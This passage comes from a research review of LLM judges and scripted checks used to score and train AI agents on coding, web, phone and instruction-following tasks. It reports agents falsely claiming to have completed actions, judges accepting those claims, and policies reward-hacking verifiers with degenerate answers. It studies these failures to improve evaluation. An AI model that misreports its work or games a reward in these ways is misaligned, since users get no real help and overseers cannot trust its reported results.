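| Judge | False-accept rate, median (range) | False-reject rate, median | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
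| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% | 5.1 | 16.5 |

These judges are lenient, whereas the one that predicted test results for Nechnech and colleagues rejected almost half of the working functions. More importantly, their false-accept rates vary widely between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate is 7.5% for one agent and 95% for another, so a single figure for it would be nearly meaningless.

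Some of that spread could come from the issues, because a strong agent fails mostly on hard ones, where bad patches may be more difficult to spot. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same issues. The judges still accepted failed patches from the better agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's pass rate and this adjusted measure of false acceptance averaged 0.82 over the three judges, and the stronger half of the agents scored 21 to 26 points higher on the measure than the weaker half. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the verdicts among patches with the same issue and test result.

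The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but the false acceptance rate rose faster. The Youden index, adjusted in the same way, therefore fell as agents improved, with an average correlation of −0.75. The judges were worst at telling good patches from bad for the agents a developer would most want to compare.

Li later repeated the analysis on eight submissions built with OpenHands, a different agent program, and the correlation with false acceptance was even higher, at 0.94. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to mini-SWE-agent, but Li used the same issues and judges as before, so it may not hold for other tasks.

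Nobody knows why this happens. Results on SWE-bench count against one natural guess, that strong agents' failures are near misses. Li expected judges to accept more failed patches on issues that many other agents had solved, having seen that pattern in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks. Instead, false acceptance fell by 38 to 48 points from issues that no other agent solved to issues that all of them solved. Persuasive summaries by capable agents don't seem to explain it either. In a randomized test, adding the agent's own final message to the patch changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, with no change distinguishable from zero. A stronger model's wrong patch may look more like professional code, but Li didn't test that.

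### Twenty upgrades

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, before collecting any verdicts. With three judges, this gives 60 comparisons. The differential error was detectable in 32 of them after adjustment for multiple tests. A simulated judge that treats every agent alike on a given issue would produce a detectable differential error in about 1% of comparisons. The test uses the Youden index of both versions together, so its differential error differs slightly from the δ defined above.

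The uncorrected errors nevertheless averaged only 3.8 points because two larger errors partly cancelled. According to the tests, the new versions were about 6 points better on average. A judge with an index of 0.3, which is typical here, would shrink that gain by about 4 points. But the differential error averaged 6.8 points in favor of the new version, so the uncorrected results overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average.

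This also explains why the correction increased the error so much. It removed the shrinkage, which had masked part of the differential error, and then divided what was left by a very small number (6.8 / 0.3 is about 23). The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the corrected comparison was worse in 59 of 60 cases. In 35% of cases, the corrected pass rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to clip it to the nearest limit.

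Part of this increase in error is noise, since the estimates of F and J are uncertain and the correction magnifies that uncertainty too. But for a simulated judge whose errors don't depend on the agent, the correction increased the error by a factor of only about 1.7. The actual factor was 5.2, so noise can't account for most of it. The increase also depends on the judge. It was much smaller for a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, where the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it scored.

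The effect on release decisions was milder. If a developer ships only when the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, the judge and the tests lead to different decisions in 11 of 60 comparisons. In eight, only the judge's scores establish an improvement, and in three only the tests do. The judge never confidently picks the worse version. The simulated judge with no differential error disagrees with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons, because shrinkage hides real gains, so the 11 disagreements alone aren't evidence of differential error. Individual comparisons can still be far off. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a higher effort setting and a new release of mini-SWE-agent, its pass rate fell by 0.4 points, but the judged gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

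### The same failure elsewhere

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had already derived the division by J and found a worse case. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with intervals that firmly excluded zero. One judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the judges were too poor for the corrected estimates to be useful, with intervals of about −64 to +53 points for one judge and nearly as wide for the other.

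On mathematics questions, Fiedler's check for a difference between the two indices was inconclusive, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind when the models were practically tied. Failing to detect a change in the error rates is therefore weak grounds for reusing them.

Judges of customer-service agents also do well on broad rankings and worse on close calls. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) scored 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench, where most of the reward comes from checking the final state of a database. A judge ranked them in almost the same order as the reward did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' rewards differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for larger gaps. Some of that 31% comes from noise in the reward, which can barely resolve such small differences. *What Does an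 LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) also finds that close rankings on τ²-bench and SWE-bench are often unresolved. In *GAUGE*, recalibrating the judge for different types of simulated customer didn't help either. It raised a rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the fit, but the correlation was only 0.68 on customer types left out of the fit.

### A judge that preferred the worse agent

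Li found one statistically clear case, on the older τ-bench, in which the judge and the reward ranked two agents in opposite orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 108 retail tasks four times, answering a simulated customer and changing records in a database. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

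The explanation seems to be a rule in the store's policy against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation. Only 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained any violation. The reward doesn't depend on this rule, but the judge's instructions required a successful agent to follow the policy.

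Across the retail tasks and a smaller set of airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 successful conversations by Claude and 236 by GPT-4o. It cited the rule in 31.7% of the Claude rejections, or about 111, and in none of the GPT-4o rejections. Without those 111, the counts would be almost equal, at 239 and 236. This assumes that the judge would have accepted all 111 conversations without the rule, which its written reasons can't prove.

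The judge and the reward measured different things, so a difference in the agents' habits became a difference in error rates. The judge's preference was not simply a mistake, since a shop that cares about the rule might also prefer GPT-4o. The other three judges had the same instructions and favored Claude, but exaggerated its lead to between 11.3 and 21.1 points. Correcting one agent's score with the other's error rates made the scores less accurate for all four judges, with an average error of 46 points on the retail tasks.

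### Labelling a sample of the new version's work

The alternative to old error rates is fresh labels. For a random sample of tasks, the developer runs the tests on both versions' patches and computes the difference. The judge scores all the tasks, and its verdicts can make the estimate more precise:

estimate = tested difference on the sample + λ × (judged difference on all tasks − judged difference on the sample)

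Suppose the tests put the new version 4 points ahead on the sample, while the judge puts it 6 points ahead on the sample and 5 points ahead on all tasks. The sample was probably slightly favorable to the new version. With a weight λ of 0.2, the estimate becomes 4 + 0.2 × (5 − 6) = 3.8. The judge's bias does not bias the estimate, however large δ is, because it affects both judged differences and cancels on average.

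The gain in precision is small. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval was on average 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it, or about 5% narrower. Setting λ to 1 instead of tuning it widened the interval to 19.8 points, which is worse than not using the judge.

Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues, so only the issues where their results differ show which version is better. The judge's verdicts predict those differences poorly. Across issues, the median correlation between the differences in the judge's verdicts and the differences in test results was 0.21.

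Even the narrower interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, but half of the 20 upgrades changed the pass rate by less than 5 points. In Li's planning example, two versions get different results on a quarter of 300 tasks. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would then require about 217 labelled pairs without a judge, or 202 with a judge somewhat better than these.

### Are the tests right?

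So far "false acceptance" has meant accepting a patch that fails the tests, but the audits of SWE-bench showed that tests can be wrong. Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches, giving it the issue, the maintainers' patch and their tests for each one, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts.

| Patches | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, but at least two judges accepted them | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
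| Passed the tests, but at least two judges rejected them | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, and all judges rejected them | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, and all judges accepted them | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

On this evidence, most of the false acceptances are real, but only about half of the false rejections are. Many of the false rejections may be bad patches that weak tests let through, which would fit METR's finding that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass. In 18 of the 41 cases in the first row, GPT-5.5 also flagged that the tests required details missing from the issue.

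Faulty tests do not appear to explain why false acceptance rises with capability. They could if they unfairly failed good patches from strong agents more often than those from weak agents, but GPT-5.5's assessments showed no such trend. The correlation between an agent's pass rate and the share of its accepted failures that were disputed was −0.003. Adjusting for the disputed cases lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 points.

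However, GPT-5.5 is also a language model, so the patches that fool the judges may fool it too. Seeing the maintainers' patch should help, but could also make it too strict with unusual solutions. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither has supplied any labels yet.

There are other reasons for caution. Li is the sole author, and GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped with the design, code, analysis and writing. Li fixed the plan before requesting the verdicts for the main experiment, but in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the order. The individual verdicts are also private. Claude Opus 5.5 was supposed to be a fourth judge in the main analysis but stopped responding after 87.5% of the patches. Li discloses all this and keeps a detailed log of changes. Fiedler's independent results make the failure of shared error rates easy to believe, but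 the exact figures need replication.

### From versions to training steps

The algebra applies to any two policies, including two checkpoints of one training run. The rise in average reward equals the true improvement times the earlier checkpoint's Youden index J, plus δ. If δ is positive, the average reward can rise even when the policy has not improved, and correcting it with error rates from the start of training leaves an error of δ / J.

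Li's measurements apply less directly here. Li's agents are mostly different models, whereas neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so δ between them might be much smaller. But Li's comparisons did not involve training any agent on the judges' verdicts. A policy in training is rewarded for every false acceptance, so δ may keep growing.

Experiments show that a fixed judge's error rate can change within a single training run. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic using a checking program that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The program never changed, but its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 because the policy had learned to give answers close enough to be accepted. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a fixed LLM judge without reference answers supplied the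 reward for grade-school mathematics. The judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

Drift isn't inevitable, at least in a short run. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor used stayed well calibrated for 100 steps, though it was much larger than the policy it scored.

The claim that Li's capability gradient would weaken training is also an inference. In GRPO, an equal rise in the acceptance of right and wrong answers would largely cancel out. Training depends instead on the average reward gap between right and wrong answers, which for a yes-or-no judge is the Youden index on the current policy's answers. In the worked example, the index falls from 0.60 to 0.49 between versions. If the same happened during training, the judge would get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the policy improved. Nobody has yet measured this across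 the checkpoints of a coding agent.

Detecting drift in a judge's error rates requires labels on the current policy's rollouts. Rescoring a fixed set of old, labelled rollouts shows whether the judge has changed, but it can't detect new mistakes on new kinds of output. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a training method that keeps re-estimating a checker's false-reject rate by having an LLM recheck answers the checker rejected in recent rollouts. The estimate is updated as the policy changes, but it depends on the LLM, whose own error rates can drift in the same way.

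## Web and phone tasks: scripted checks, LLM judges and experts

Most comparisons in software repair treat the unit tests as correct, so mistakes in the tests are hard to see. For agents that operate websites and phones, researchers have also had experts label the attempts, which lets them count the errors of both the scripted checks and the LLM judges.

### What the script and the judge look at

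*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by agents at 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena runs its own copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and AssistantBench sends agents to real websites. WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ use a commercial platform for office work. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 was not tested on VisualWebArena because it can't read images.

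Each benchmark comes with scripts that check whether an agent succeeded, and someone has to write the rule for every task. Depending on the task, a script in WebArena or VisualWebArena compares the agent's answer with a stored string, checks the final web address, runs a small program on the page's HTML or examines an image on the page.

An LLM judge doesn't need a rule written for each task. In the simplest design that Lù and colleagues tested, the judge gets the goal, the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent wrote at each step and the final page. The page is either a screenshot or an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of its buttons, links and other elements. The judge writes an explanation and then a verdict. Nine of the 12 judges in the study use this design with different models and page formats. The other three follow earlier designs, two of which have a model describe the final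 screenshot or summarize what changed between pages.

Six experts in web-agent research supplied the reference labels. They looked at the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and discussed ambiguous cases until they settled on a label.

### Opposite errors

The table compares the scripts and four of the judges on the 1,106 test-set attempts. The false-accept rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and success rates, which imply that the experts accepted 295 attempts.

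| Source | Precision | Recall | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with page text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with page text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| NNetNav (an earlier design) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

The scripts rejected almost half of the successful attempts. No judge reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. Yet the scripts agreed with the experts about 85% of the time and the GPT-4o judge about 86%, because most attempts in this set are failures. They differ more on the Youden index, which is 0.52 for the scripts and 0.70 for the judge.

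The scripts' overall precision is also far below the 99% that rule-based checkers reach in mathematics, but it varies by benchmark. The scripts had 100% precision and 92% recall on WorkArena, compared with 79% precision and 54% recall on WebArena.

These errors shift the success rates that a developer would report. On WebArena they were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
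| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The scripts underestimated every agent, while the judge overestimated them all. The scripts scored GPT-4o 16.7 points too low here and 18.5 points too low on VisualWebArena, where the judge scored it 11.9 points too high. On WorkArena++, however, the judge underestimated GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

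On WebArena, the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL, but the scripts scored it 3.9 points below and the LLM judge 2.6 points below. Checking the scripts against the judge would therefore have seemed to confirm the wrong ranking. The same thing happened on WorkArena++. On VisualWebArena, the two agents tied under the scripts, while GPT-4o was well ahead according to both the judge and the experts.

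These reversals rest on few tasks. On WebArena, GPT-4o's 9-point lead is 7 tasks out of 78. The reversal there is still easy to explain, because the scripts underestimated GPT-4o by 16.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL by only 3.8. Their errors depended on the agent, as the judges' errors did in Li's study of coding agents. The judge didn't favor its own model, since it overestimated Qwen2.5-VL by 19.3 points and GPT-4o by only 7.7.

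### A national park and a box of cereal

One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The script rejected the answer because it required exactly "Acadia National Park". This is the same kind of false reject as in mathematics. Some models may answer in sentences more often than others, which could help explain why the scripts treated the agents so differently, but Lù and colleagues don't test this.

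The false acceptance occurred on a VisualWebArena shopping task in which the user wants to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, Cocoa Puffs, and put it in the cart, but stopped without placing the order. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal and marked the attempt as a success. A script that looked for a completed order would have rejected the attempt.

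In other false acceptances, the judge repeated a claim the agent had made. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge then cited the filter as a reason for accepting the attempt. Li found almost no such effect with coding agents, possibly because a patch contains most of the evidence a judge needs, whereas a judge that sees only the last page has to rely on the agent's account of the earlier ones.

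### Phone tasks and newer judges

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, also compared LLM judges with human labels, using 931 attempts at 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. They combined six judge designs with five models to make 30 judges. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge, which was also one of the simplest, used Gemini 3 Flash and was given up to 48 screenshots spread over the whole attempt, without the agent's reasoning. Its precision was 87.6% and its recall 96.3%.

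These results also show that an LLM judge's leniency depends on the model. With the same design, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a precision of 73% and a recall of 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 92% and a recall of 79%. Wang and colleagues then looked at attempts misjudged by at least four of the five designs borrowed from earlier benchmarks. With Qwen, 71 of these 78 errors were false acceptances, often where the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were false rejections, most often because the judge relied too much on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier.

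*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stricter judge in a simulation of phone-style apps. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 34 of 100 attempts, whereas a majority vote of three experts passed 44. It wrongly accepted only 2 of the 56 failures but rejected 12 of the 44 successes. Its instructions probably contribute to this strictness, because they require an attempt to meet five criteria to pass, including accurate information and no side effects.

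On desktop tasks, LLM judges have come close to people at recognizing finished work. In *OSWORLD-PRO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.3 on whether a step completed its subgoal, compared with 97.6 for a second person. It was much worse at telling whether a subgoal was possible, scoring 61.9 against 91.6. A script that checks only the final files can't provide either kind of information, so it gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth.

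### How high measured agreement can go

People don't always agree on whether an agent succeeded. In the Android study, two to four graduate students labelled each attempt independently, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. The best judge matched these final labels 90.9% of the time, slightly more often than the students matched each other.

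That doesn't make the judge better than a student. Two people disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their agreement rate combines the mistakes of both. Suppose each student has the same chance *a* of giving the right label, and their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement between two students = a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.884 when *a* is about 0.94. On these assumptions, a single student is right more often than the best judge, and a judge's measured accuracy can exceed 88.4%.

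The actual limit on a judge's measured accuracy comes from mistakes that remain in the labels, because a flawless judge would disagree with every one of them. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label only GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena, and the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. By the same formula, each expert is right about 94% of the time, so a flawless judge would appear about 94% accurate if every label came from one such expert.

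Its measured recall would be even lower, at only about 84%. Failures outnumber successes in this data by almost three to one, so most of the wrong labels would be failures marked as successes, and the judge's correct rejections of them would count as missed successes. The actual labels are probably better than that, since the experts discussed ambiguous cases and one judge has a measured recall of 90%. Still, a difference of a few points between two good judges may reflect errors in the labels more than a difference in the judges' accuracy.

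### What a judge misses when it sees only the reply

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) avoids uncertain labels by planting the errors. The setting is a simulated customer-support desk, not a website or a phone. A scripted agent handles each request correctly by identifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, paying the refund or passing the case on, and replying. A program then introduces one fault into a copy of the run. Mohammadi tested 300 of these faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, alongside 100 clean ones.

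A set of eight rules and two LLM judges checked the runs. Both judges used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but one was prompted to check every step and the other received only the customer's request and the final reply. The last column gives the share of faulty copies that the reply-only judge flagged minus the share of their clean originals that it flagged.

| Planted fault | Flagged by rules | Flagged by step judge | Reply-only judge, faulty minus clean |
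|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Stops before acting | 100% | 96% | 66 points |
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% | 16 points |

The rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two, because no rule checks the required order of lookups or the text of the reply. The step judge caught the faults in lookup order but missed most of those in the reply text. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records, and the judge rated the run fault-free with a confidence of 0.92.

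The rules and the step judge complement each other, but unevenly. The rules caught 200 of the 300 faults, the judge caught 257, and together they caught 259, so adding the rules to the judge catches only two more. Both missed the remaining 41 faults, which were all invented promises. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean runs.

Four of the faults leave the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the reply-only judge can't detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these faults, but it flagged the clean originals just as often because it was reading the same text. A test that contains only faulty runs can therefore count flags as detections even when they have nothing to do with the faults.

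A script that inspects the final records would do better than a judge that reads only the reply. It would catch the 125 faults that changed the refund or prevented a required hand-over, but it would miss the other 175, which leave the final records correct. For example, an agent might skip the eligibility check for a customer who turns out to be eligible.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 requests at the desk, the rules and an outcome check flagged 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. A later pass of the step judge caught only 6 of the 13, although the judge had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

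### When the verdict becomes the reward

Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure of a judge because a false acceptance rewards the agent for failing, while a false rejection mostly wastes a good attempt. The two examples from their study show why this is reasonable.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the cereal task. None buys the cereal, but two put it in the cart and claim to have bought it. A correct script gives all eight a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing. If a judge accepts the two false claims, those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO. The policy then becomes more likely to stop at the cart and claim a purchase, which leads to more false acceptances.

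If all eight attempts at the park question are correct but only one gives the bare name, the script rewards only that one, with an advantage of +2.65, and pushes the policy away from full sentences. The policy learns a style it didn't need, but its answers stay correct, and the script will reject fewer of them in future. False rejections do more harm when they rule out a valid way of doing the task, or when they hit every successful attempt and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

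Showing the judge the agent's reasoning adds a risk, because the policy writes that text and can learn which claims earn a reward. Leaving the reasoning out may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the Android study, adding it to three screenshots raised accuracy by 1.7 points with GPT-5-mini and not at all with Qwen.

Wang and colleagues also tested their judges as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, with GRPO on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark whose scripts inspect the state of the phone. Only the reward differed between the four runs. The last two columns give success rates on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks.

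| Reward source | Agreement with human labels | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld scripts | 94.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The more accurate reward sources produced better agents. The phone scripts had an advantage because they also scored the finished agents, so any quirk they rewarded in training also counted as success in the evaluation. But they matched the human labels far more often than the web scripts did, and a well-made script that inspects the phone's actual state is probably the better reward even without that advantage.

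The last two rows are close to a direct test of which errors matter more. Both judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 scored 1.5 points higher at its best checkpoint, but the two agents did equally well at the end. This is very weak evidence that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, and Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive. The main reasons to favor precision are still the mechanism and the collapses seen in mathematics.

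A judge used to rank finished agents needs a different balance of precision and recall. Across the 30 judges in the Android study, precision did not correlate with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking of agents. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90.

Scripts and judges often fail on different attempts, so combining them is an obvious next step. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for agents that use graphical interfaces, reports a trend towards rewards built from several sources, because scripts are reliable but hard to extend to new tasks. The four Android runs each used a single source, so we can't tell from them whether a combination would have trained a better agent. The closest controlled comparison is by Shum and colleagues in software repair, where the combined reward did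 best.

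## Instruction following: a verifier that sees only part of the task

In the web and phone studies, expert labels showed which was wrong when a script and a judge disagreed. Sometimes neither is wrong. This often happens when a request includes a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, because the verifier checks only the constraint while the judge rates the whole answer.

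Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do? Use at most 60 words and include the phrase 'in writing'." The policy's entire answer is "In writing." The verifier correctly passes it with a reward of 1, because it has only two words and includes the phrase. A judge gives it 1 out of 10, which is also correct, because the tenant has learned nothing.

The verdict is correct if the reference label means "met the constraints", but it is a false acceptance if the label means "helped the tenant", and better code wouldn't prevent that. An expert can't settle this disagreement by checking more carefully, because someone has to decide what the reward should cover.

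Verifiers for constraints also have ordinary bugs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a verifier that read the first answer tag in a response instead of the last, so it graded the wrong text whenever a model quoted its instructions. The bug affected at least 7,581 results. The researchers found it by having an LLM judge recheck the same constraints and then confirming the discrepancies by hand. Limiting the judge to the constraint is a good way to separate such bugs from disagreements that arise because the verifier sees only part of the task. If the judge and verifier still disagree, one of them is wrong.

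### What each source misses

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well code and LLM judges picked which of two responses better followed the instructions. In some pairs the worse response broke only "hard" constraints (length, format or keywords), and in others only "soft" ones (style or content).

| Source | Right on hard constraints | Right on soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% |
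| LLM judge (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the 13.2% probably reflects ties counted as failures. Code that checks only length and keywords gives the same score to two responses that differ only in style.

Reward sources that rate whole answers can miss the specific constraints that a verifier checks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which only one of four answers satisfies a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. The best reward model listed picked that answer 66.3% of the time, and several others did so less than 45% of the time. The best model picked the one on-topic answer out of four 98.4% of the time.

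Giving a judge a list of constraints doesn't fully solve this. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) measured how well judges detect violated constraints, including subjective ones. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 score of 0.68 and the much smaller Qwen-3-32B had 0.34, compared with 0.74 for people. Replacing the verifier with a judge would therefore introduce new errors.

### Higher constraint scores, worse answers

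In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a verifier as the only reward. The model's score rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, their benchmark of constraints that don't appear in training, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge assesses general answers. In one example from the paper, the answer to a question about the best price for flowers repeats the required keywords in bold, over and over, and never mentions a price.

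Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behavior in frontier models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's verifiers and had LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to receive lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request, but when the user also asked for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00.

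Comparing different models can't establish that the reward caused this, so Yoon and colleagues trained five policies with GRPO: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3. Each training prompt had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share that the response met. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

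Some of that loss could come from following the constraints, since a judge that rates only how well a response serves the request may mark it down for lacking depth that a 20-word limit rules out. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the untrained policy had already satisfied the constraints, so better answers within the constraints were clearly possible. One user asked for an explanation of a Python function that used no word more than five times. The untrained policy gave a decent explanation that met this constraint, while a trained policy answered "config".

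### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the answer, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The factor p(c | x, y) is the chance that the answer satisfies the constraints, which the verifier checks. The verifier reward leaves out the other factor, p(y | x), which is how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. For example, p(y | x) is very low for "In writing." as a reply to a plain question about a deposit.

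The policy from before training can estimate this factor, because a language model assigns a probability to every token. Yoon and colleagues average its log-probability over the answer's tokens, given only the request. The average was −1.50 for Qwen3-1.7B's own constrained answers, or a typical token probability of 0.22. After training with the verifier alone, it was −5.91, or a typical token probability of about 0.003.

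Simply adding a bonus for likely answers creates another loophole, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), instead rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range:

1. Before training, the policy answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without.
2. A frozen copy of the policy computes the average log-probability of both answers, given the request alone. The constrained answer sets the lower bound and the unconstrained one sets the upper bound.
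3. During training, the frozen copy scores every rollout in the same way.
4. A rollout below the lower bound keeps its verifier reward. Between the bounds it gets an extra 0.1 if it met at least one constraint. Above the upper bound its reward is 0.

If the lower bound turns out to be higher than the upper one, no rollout gets the bonus. Here are some invented values for the tenant's request, with bounds of −1.6 and −0.9:

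| Answer | Average log-probability | Verifier reward | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In writing." | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Useful advice that meets both constraints | −1.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| A stock sentence with the phrase, repeated | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful advice within 60 words, without the phrase | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The useless answer still gets a reward of 1, so CALIF gives a better answer only a slightly higher reward. There are at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and the bonus can't make up for failing one.

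The effect of the bonus under GRPO depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all eight rollouts meet every constraint and three get the bonus, those three have an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. If instead the group has two rollouts that meet no constraints, three that are compliant but useless, and three that are good, the useless ones have an advantage of +0.47 and the good ones +0.68. The correction is strongest when the policy already satisfies the constraints.

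### How well the correction works

Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Bonus for any likely answer | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
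| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

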